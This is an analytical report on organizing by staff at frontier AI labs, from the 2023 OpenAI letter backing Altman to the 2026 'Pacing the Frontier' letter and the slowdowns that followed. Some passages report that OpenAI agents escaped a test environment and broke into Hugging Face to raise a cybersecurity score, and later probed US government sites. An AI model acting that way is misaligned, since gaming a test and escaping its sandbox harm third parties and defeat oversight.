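|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| About half | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Nearly all | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Without the offer, she is better off leaving only if nearly everyone else goes, but with it, she is better off leaving once about half of them do. Each new signature makes a large departure more likely, which makes staying less attractive to everyone who hasn't signed. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also said the company would match OpenAI employees' current compensation.

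Signing was even less risky than leaving, because signers would have to leave only if the board held out. The more people signed, the more likely the board was to give in, and the less likely anyone was to have to keep the promise. The signers' numbers also protected them, since a company can hardly fire 700 employees.

Meanwhile, refusing to sign got harder as more people signed, because a missing name stood out more. Once 745 out of 770 had signed, only 25 had not, and it wasn't hard to work out who they were because the press published the signers' names.

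This makes it hard to know whether staff meant to join Microsoft. Nadella testified that he worried about employees leaving en masse. But California Insider reports that he made the offer to prevent the "wholesale implosion" of OpenAI, which would have wiped out Microsoft's investment. Jo-Ellen Pozner, an outside management scholar quoted by Abrams and Williams, predicted that most of the signers would follow Altman if the board wasn't careful. But a researcher who dreaded working at Microsoft could still have signed, reasonably expecting that she would never have to go.

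### How much a signature reveals

People had so many reasons to sign that we can infer very little from a signature about whether the signer favored speed or safety. An example with made-up numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a company has 500 speed-minded and 500 safety-minded employees, and that 98 percent of the speed-minded and 90 percent of the safety-minded would sign. Then 490 speed-minded and 450 safety-minded employees sign, for a total of 940. The chance that a randomly chosen signer is speed-minded is 490 out of 940, or about 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for a randomly chosen employee.

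A refusal would be stronger evidence of a person's views than a signature. Of the 60 people who refuse, 50 are safety-minded and 10 are speed-minded, so a randomly chosen refuser has an 83 percent chance of being safety-minded.

The 52 percent doesn't depend much on the rates chosen, because when almost everyone signs, the signers are almost the same group as the workforce. If 97 percent of the company signs, as at OpenAI, and the split is still even, the most lopsided result comes when all 500 speed-minded employees sign, along with 470 of the safety-minded. Even then, only 51.5 percent of the signers are speed-minded.

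The 97 percent total can't show how many of the staff were speed-minded. If 98 percent of speed-minded employees and 90 percent of safety-minded employees would have signed, an even split would produce a total of 94 percent, and seven-eighths of the staff would have to be speed-minded to reach 97. But if 96 percent of safety-minded employees would have signed, an even split would produce exactly 97 percent. Nobody knows the true rates to within six percentage points.

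There is a little data on whether safety researchers signed. Nine researchers who wrote an OpenAI paper on using AI to explain the inner workings of language models still worked at the company in November 2023. Only five of them were on the published list when it had 702 names, or about 91 percent of the staff. Nine people is a tiny sample, and some of the other four may have signed later. One of the four was Leike, who wanted the board to resign anyway. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that safety researchers were more reluctant to sign than their colleagues.

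### Did staff choose speed over safety?

Critics of the outcome can make a serious case that the staff voted for speed. OpenAI's board had the legal power to slow the company down, and the staff forced most of its members out. They demanded the removal of the directors with the most expertise in AI and its risks, and asked for no safety commitments. The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the new OpenAI was "laser-focused on growth".

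Some later events fit this view. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Piedmont Exedra reports that at the end of 2024 the company told her it was dissolving both her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and the superalignment team. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI abandoned a public commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing power to long-term safety research, after using that commitment to recruit people.

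These events are some evidence of what the letter led to, though the link is uncertain. Aschenbrenner blamed a habit of always finding something more urgent than long-term safety research, and Altman had run the company for years before the board fired him. The events are much weaker evidence of what the signers wanted, since nobody signing on that Monday knew what would happen to the safety teams.

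The best reply to the critics is that nobody had asked the staff to choose between speed and safety. Neither the chief operating officer, in a memo, nor the WilmerHale investigators attributed the firing to safety concerns, and the board hadn't proposed to delay a model or stop a training run.

This reply is mostly right, but it excuses the staff a little too easily. People who considered independent safety oversight essential could have asked for it in the letter, for example by demanding a safety specialist on the new board. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the text, so the demands may reflect investors' priorities as well as employees'. More than 700 employees still signed it. For those few days, at least, they cared more about holding the company together than about who would oversee its safety. That falls well short of a preference for speed, but it should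 worry anyone counting on staff to defend safety oversight without being asked.

The letter does show that OpenAI's employees would not make sacrifices for a board decision they had been given no reason to trust. The directors were asking them to risk a share sale, a chief executive many of them admired, and possibly the company itself, without explaining why. The sale was due to close within weeks, and if the board had waited until then to make its case to staff, more of them might have sided with it. But waiting would also have given Altman time to find out about the plan, which Sutskever feared.

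## What else did staff organize for before the summer of 2026?

The 2023 OpenAI letter was about who should run the company. In their other campaigns, lab employees mostly organized over how customers use AI, whether staff may speak about risks, and what the law should require. They rarely asked anyone to develop AI more slowly.

| Campaign | Request | Who took part | Employer's position | Result |
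|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, 2018 | Military use: end a Pentagon contract | Thousands of Google employees | Defended the contract at first | Google let the contract lapse |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Whistleblowing: freedom to report risks | 13 people, 5 of them current staff | OpenAI agreed that debate matters | Some legal protection in 2025 |
| SB 1047 statement, September 2024 | Regulation: sign a California safety bill | More than 100 current and former staff of five labs | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | The governor vetoed it |
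| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Military use: keep two limits | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees | OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed the limits | OpenAI signed a deal, then tightened it on surveillance |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | Military use: refuse classified work | More than 600 Google employees | Wanted the work | Google signed a deal |
| DeepMind union drive, 2025 onward | Military use, ethics oversight, job security | Union members in a London office of 1,000 to 1,200 | Declined to recognize the unions voluntarily | Staff vote still to come in December 2026 |

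### Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and several resigned (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Executives defended the contract at first but let it lapse in 2019. They also publicly committed not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

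This is the clearest win in the table, and staff achieved it against their leaders' initial wishes. But it didn't last. Google removed the commitment from its website in February 2025, and the Pentagon found other contractors for the drone work. These were Palantir, according to Lovely, and Amazon and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Computer Weekly cites reports that the US military has since used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

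### The right to warn

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn", an open letter on whistleblowing. Only five of the 13 still worked at those companies, and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously.

They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff criticize openly. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

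A recent OpenAI practice prompted the first request. The company had asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. It dropped the practice in May 2024, shortly before the letter came out. OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that debate is important and pointing to its anonymous hotline.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling the company reckless but offering few details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI, but a weaker one of the signers' request, since they were objecting to the confidentiality agreements that kept them from giving details.

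California later put protections for whistleblowers at large AI developers into SB 53. But the dispute continues at Google DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the company's military contracts, published her employment agreement, which barred her from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is now looking to amend such employment agreements retroactively. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff in London were still complaining about the restrictions in November 2026.

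A right to warn would probably promote caution, because people are more likely to need protection when they report a danger than when they praise a product. But a company could grant all four requests and still train models at the same speed.

### The statement for SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

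In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that companies could feasibly test for those risks and take reasonable precautions.

The leaders of the five companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it. Signing therefore meant publicly contradicting the company's position for OpenAI employees, but not for xAI employees. The number of signatories also combines people who had careers at stake with people who had already left. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

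Of the requests in the table, this one came closest to restraining development itself. A developer that couldn't show its model was reasonably safe might have had to hold it back, and the same rule would have applied to its rivals. An employee who opposed a unilateral slowdown could therefore still support the bill. But the bill set no limit on how fast a company could train models, and most releases would probably have gone ahead on time.

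### Two letters from 2025

Former OpenAI employees joined a group that wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. The group wanted the non-profit to keep control of OpenAI when the company restructured. Fortune quotes their argument that losing this control would "violate the special fiduciary duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries". In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in charge. The former employees had already left, so they could not threaten to strike or quit, and any influence they had came through the attorneys general.

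Their request contrasts with the events of November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff helped to push out most of the non-profit's board. Some of the same people could have supported both without contradicting themselves, since someone can dislike a particular board and still want a non-profit to have the final say.

Later that year, Amazon employees published a letter warning that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the earth. They also objected to the pace of Amazon's AI push, making theirs one of the few staff letters of the period that were partly about speed. Amazon had just announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Fortune (2025) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the cuts, pointed to a memo in which senior vice president Beth Galetti wrote that AI was letting companies "innovate much faster than ever before". The letter was more about Amazon's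 use of AI and its data centers than about training frontier models. Workers who fear for their jobs may want a slower rollout for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful" purposes. It wanted to rule out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and strike targets without human oversight. In response, the government canceled its contracts with the company and designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies.

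Employees of Google and OpenAI supported their rival Anthropic by asking their own leaders to "put aside their differences" and "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, The Decoder reports.

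The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If they were right, the companies were in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each would refuse if it expected the other to refuse. Employees at both companies tried to provide that assurance with a joint letter.

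On the evening of Thursday, February 26, the letter had more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. By Saturday, it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan puts the number of signers at nearly 900 by March 10. The organizers checked that signers were current employees but let them stay anonymous to the public.

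The 93 signers were about 2 percent of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees at the time, compared with the 97 percent who signed the November 2023 letter. The two letters aren't directly comparable, because the later one had no executives campaigning for it and no job offer behind it. Still, the gap is some reason to doubt that OpenAI's staff would organize for restraint on the scale they reached in 2023.

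Signers weren't asking for anything their leaders had publicly rejected. Sam Altman had said he supported Anthropic's limits, and Dean had expressed support too. But on Friday afternoon, Altman told OpenAI's staff at a company meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, and the company announced a deal within hours (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). The deal ended the assurance that employees had tried to give one another about a day earlier.

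Some OpenAI staff objected openly to the Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he didn't think "this deal was worth it". Others wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and explain it to concerned employees. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a memo in which Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

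OpenAI and the Pentagon then amended the contract. The new wording, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published, bars the military from "intentionally" using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and covers personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Legal experts doubted how enforceable the amendment was. It did not address autonomous weapons, so the signers got at best half of what they wanted.

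Staff pressure probably contributed to the change in the surveillance terms, since Altman addressed his memo to staff, but the terms might have changed without it. Customers were making Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and critics outside OpenAI were also attacking the deal.

In March, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. One of their arguments was that punishing a leading AI company would hurt the "industrial and scientific competitiveness" of the United States. A federal judge in California later ruled the blacklisting illegal, though another court left a separate designation in place after an emergency challenge.

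The brief is harder to classify than the letter. Its signers defended a company's right to restrict its product, but they also appealed to the country's interest in staying ahead in AI, so someone who wants faster development could have comfortably signed it.

### Google's classified contract

Google employees tried again in April with a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They also worried that harmful uses could happen without employees learning of them. The signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

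That week, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said it was proud to support national security.

Three changes help explain why staff won in 2018 but lost in 2026. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Hundreds of people signed in 2026, compared with thousands in 2018. And by the time Google signed its contract, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon already had similar ones, so a refusal would have sent the work to competitors.

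### The union at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind union drive is the only effort described here that tried to build a permanent organization. It began in 2025, when about 300 London employees sought to join the Communication Workers Union, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind staff plan to join union against military AI*. They objected to Google's sales to defense groups and its ties with the Israeli government. Five people had already quit over these concerns.

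In May 2026, 98 percent of the union's voting members at DeepMind backed a request for formal recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite. The vote did not include employees outside the union, whose views are still unknown. The number of voters isn't public, but if 300 members had voted, 98 percent would be 294 people, less than a third of the roughly 1,000 staff the unions wanted to represent.

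The members' demands were mainly about military use and ethics:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military
- the return of the commitment on weapons and surveillance that Google dropped in 2025
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds
- stronger protection for whistleblowers

A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork added a more traditional union concern, assurances about layoffs caused by automation. None of these demands would require DeepMind to train its next model more slowly. The campaign's planned research strikes might slow development, but employees would end them once Google conceded on military contracts, and development would then return to its old pace.

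Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the two sides get 20 working days to negotiate, which they can extend. If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognize a union. In May, the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) predicted a formal ballot of staff in the coming months.

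The same two unions had applied to the Central Arbitration Committee before, in a case concerning Google's UK company. The committee published decisions on that application in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). Whatever the committee decided, Google said six months later that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognized union.

As of December 1, 2026, the DeepMind ballot had not yet taken place. Steinhorn reports that about 1,200 employees can vote and that the union will win if more vote yes than no. Organizers hope for a turnout above 50 percent. They say that management has been "timid" about opposing them since Liguori's resignation, although it suggested that unions were undemocratic. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a new law has given British unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect,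 recruit in its UK offices.

A yes vote may not let members bargain over what they want most to discuss, Google's work with the Pentagon. Management argues that the law limits bargaining to matters such as hours and holiday pay, and excludes decisions about which contracts to accept. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that a DeepMind spokesperson had already described the unions' request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". If management is right, staff could use a recognized union to meet, organize and possibly strike, but would still have to persuade Google to discuss the Pentagon.

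So far, the only union drive at a frontier lab has grown out of anger about military customers. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to human existence than about contracts with war departments, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there. Such a union could make very different demands about the pace of AI development.

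### Where is the pressure for speed?

None of the campaigns described above asked a lab to release models sooner, drop an internal restriction or buy more computing power. The competitiveness argument in the Anthropic brief is the closest to such a request, but the people who signed the brief were supporting a company that had just refused a customer.

Many employees may want speed without organizing for it, because people organize when they want something their employer isn't already providing, and frontier labs already move fast. An engineer who thinks her company should ship a model sooner can say so in a planning meeting, where her managers probably have the same goal. A team that wants more chips can ask for them in the budget. When OpenAI's superalignment team didn't get the computing power it expected, other work presumably used the chips, and nobody needed to petition for that. Journalists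 rarely hear about this kind of pressure, so a history based mostly on news coverage will miss much of it.

Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees releases a major model every six months. 150 employees would prefer a release every year, 600 are content, and 250 would prefer one every four months. The 150 write an open letter, while the 250 are only mildly impatient and do nothing. Anyone who judged the staff by the letter would think they wanted to slow down. Now suppose the leaders switch to one release a year. The 150 are satisfied, and the other 850 have a reason to complain. Many of them might never sign anything, but the potential for collective action is now on the side of faster releases, even though no employee's preferences have changed.

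What staff do when a company holds back a product is therefore a better test of what they want. Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas pressed for the public release of an early chatbot, but executives refused, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released a chatbot the following year. They didn't need to organize their colleagues, because investors were willing to fund a company that would move faster. An employee who wants all the labs to slow down can't achieve that by starting another company, which is one more reason why calls for caution are more likely than calls for speed to appear in open letters.

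## What did the July 2026 letter on pacing show?

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a short letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Unlike most earlier campaigns, this one was about the speed of AI development, and staff of competing labs signed it alongside several of the people who run those labs.

### A request for brakes

The signers' one request was for the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter's website. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to this, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that competition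 discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, despite headlines such as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause". Someone content with the current pace could sign, as Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, did. He wrote that he didn't think AI progress was dangerous yet but that labs should have the option to slow down.

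The signers also didn't describe the tools a government might need for pacing, such as ways to see who is training what, check that a rival has really stopped, and punish a company that hasn't. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but noted that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The break-in gave people a vivid reason to sign, and one Meta engineer cited it in his comment. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, Axios reports.

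### Counting the signers

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list of signers on launch day under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. That evening Andrew Trask recounted the signers at three companies and divided each count by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz published Trask's results.

| Company | Launch-day list | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
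|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

The 18 remaining people on the launch-day list worked elsewhere, for example at Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, or at Microsoft.

The shares are less certain than the counts. LinkedIn's totals come from what people write in their own profiles, so they can include contractors and former employees. Other sources put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 earlier in 2026, which would make Trask's 350 signers 7.8 percent of the company instead of 3.3 percent. OpenAI was probably larger in July than in the winter, so the true share is likely somewhere in between.

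The comparison between the labs depends on which headcounts are used. By LinkedIn's numbers, an Anthropic employee was almost three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee. If OpenAI had 4,500 staff and Anthropic really had 5,567, an Anthropic employee was only about a quarter more likely to sign. LinkedIn may have overstated Anthropic's headcount too, which would make the gap wider. Anthropic's staff very probably signed at a higher rate, but the "three times" estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

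The Google signers include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, but the headcount covers only DeepMind. If the headcount is right, DeepMind's own share must be lower than Google's 1.9 percent.

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Notebookcheck also lists DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Either senior people were more willing to sign, or the organizers tried harder to reach them.

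By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), 190 more than five days earlier. In November 2023, about 200 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed an earlier letter in roughly five hours. Whatever led people to follow one another in 2023 was weak or absent this time.

### Why the 97 percent of 2023 is not a fair comparison

About 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter to bring back Sam Altman, and between 3 and 8 percent signed the letter on pacing. The two letters gave people very different reasons to sign or not, so the gap doesn't show that staff care far more about their boss and their shares than about the speed of AI.

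In 2023, OpenAI staff feared the collapse of their company, had job offers from Microsoft, and stood out if they didn't sign. None of this was true in 2026. The signers were addressing a government that had no deadline to answer, and a few hundred extra names from OpenAI would hardly have changed its response, so an employee who agreed with the whole letter could easily not have bothered to sign it.

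She may also never have been asked to sign before the letter came out. The signing rate is the share of staff organizers reached times the share of those who agreed to sign. Suppose 350 of a company's 10,000 employees sign. The published rate is 3.5 percent whether all 10,000 considered the letter and 3.5 percent agreed to sign, or organizers approached 700 people through friends and colleagues and half agreed.

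The 2023 figure probably overstates private support for the demand, while the 2026 figure probably understates it. A ballot asking everyone the same question would measure opinion better.

The more useful comparison is with "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter on military uses of AI, which also had no job offer or threat behind it. Two days after its signatures were first reported, it had 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The July letter had 191 from Google, a third as many, and 330 from OpenAI, more than three times as many. Google's staff had campaigned against military work since 2018, so they already had networks for that cause, and OpenAI's leaders were involved in the July letter. Different organizers may also have reached different people. Still, the reversal would be hard to explain if each company's staff had a fixed level of caution that determined how many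 signed any such letter.

### Would a stronger request have won fewer signers?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The institute counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signers, none of them corporate leaders.

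That makes 15 people. The pacing letter, which made a weaker request, attracted 1,054 signers from the same three companies (counting all of Google) on its first day, about 70 times as many.

The wording can't explain all of that. In the nine months between the two, AI improved rapidly and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The institute sought support from the general public, while the July organizers went directly to lab employees. The July letter also let people sign anonymously, but this explains little, because 867 people gave their names.

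There is some direct evidence that the wording mattered. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called the July letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, wrote that pacing AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but that he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Neither seems likely to have signed a call for an immediate halt.

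Others would have gone further. The AI Daily Brief reports that the OpenAI employee known as Roon would press a magic button today to slow AI capabilities worldwide. David Clyde, who works on training new models at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

Mowshowitz thinks the drafters wrote close to the strongest text that so many important people would sign. They separated preparing to act from acting, avoided words like "pause", and did not mention the risk of human extinction. He is probably right that many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop". But the 15 signatures from October 2025 are a poor estimate of how many still would have. With the same organizers and timing, 100 lab employees or 600 might have signed a demand for an immediate coordinated slowdown.

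### Whose letter was it?

The employers were comfortable with this letter, which should temper hopes that staff will restrain them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Staff at the two companies made up 863 of the launch-day signers, or 76 percent.

Their leaders had also taken the position first. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a memo published in June, a month before the letter, in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed".

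In the signers' defense, Notebookcheck reports that the companies endorsed the letter only after it was published, so early signers couldn't be sure their employers would approve. Signers may also have agreed with their employers for their own reasons. Several wrote long comments that don't sound like official company statements, and one Google employee worried publicly that his company was making the race worse.

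The best evidence that staff acted independently of their leaders comes from Meta. On the day the letter came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist and 61 other employees signed the letter. That is a small number for such a large company, but they weren't following their chief executive's view. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the letter mainly shows that staff will support preparations for a slowdown when their leaders do too, but it can't show what they would do if their leaders objected.

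### Too soft, or too convenient?

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected that engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would close it rather than begin by saying how much it could improve people's commutes. He wanted the signers to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

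Mowshowitz, who reprinted this critique, shared some of Soares's frustration but thought the vagueness was worth accepting for the support it attracted. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, gave another reason for a modest request: tools for slowing AI are hard to design, and people can't reliably invent them during a crisis. If she is right, even someone who wants to stop AI tomorrow should want this letter to succeed. Soares's complaint matters more for interpreting the letter, because a request this mild can't count as a demand for restraint now.

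Critics on the other side suspected self-interest. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop," according to The Next Web. Others thought the biggest labs wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. In a later dispute over the labs' warnings, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

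Bores's evidence concerns OpenAI's lobbyists, and it would be unfair to blame several hundred researchers for what lobbyists did. The signers had already answered Sinofsky in part by saying that competition puts a company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. For the same reason, an employee with shares might accept a slowdown that binds every company but resist one that binds only her employer. But a company can usually withstand some delay, so it is too strong to say of the labs that "no one can slow down alone." OpenAI had already paused some training by itself when the letter came out.

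The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason, and some made it a condition. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. The chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese lab, signed the October 2025 call for a ban, which is at least a hint that not all Chinese labs oppose limits. His signature doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

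### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI's first pause in training, which had nothing to do with the letter. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety by mid-August.

OpenAI nevertheless released a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Within days, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, then quit Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 150 million views.

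That same week, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might slow down, possibly together with other labs. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether organizing an industry-wide slowdown would break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Dario Amodei went further in public, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted the US government to grant an antitrust waiver first. Altman backed the call but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver or a law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI had started writing "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe enough, before training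 runs that it expected to raise capabilities significantly.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to have to pause again.

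The following Monday, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems and a signer of the July letter, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Of all the steps that autumn, this one has the clearest link to what employees thought. But the researchers didn't need a petition or a threat to resign. They raised the concerns as part of their work, and managers who already wanted to look careful listened.

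Managers hadn't always listened to employees' safety concerns. In October, twenty members of Congress wrote to Altman about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The lawmakers, citing the New York Times, said the executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its training pause until independent oversight existed.

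Their main subject was OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, after finding disappearing messages in their chats with an outside safety researcher. They denied sharing anything confidential. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had signed the pacing letter and written that the world needed "a real slowdown option". Nothing suggests that OpenAI fired her for signing. But OpenAI was dismissing people who had talked to outsiders about safety while it slowed its training, so staff could reasonably doubt that the company would welcome their criticism just because it agreed with them about pacing.

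Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says no incident caused the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

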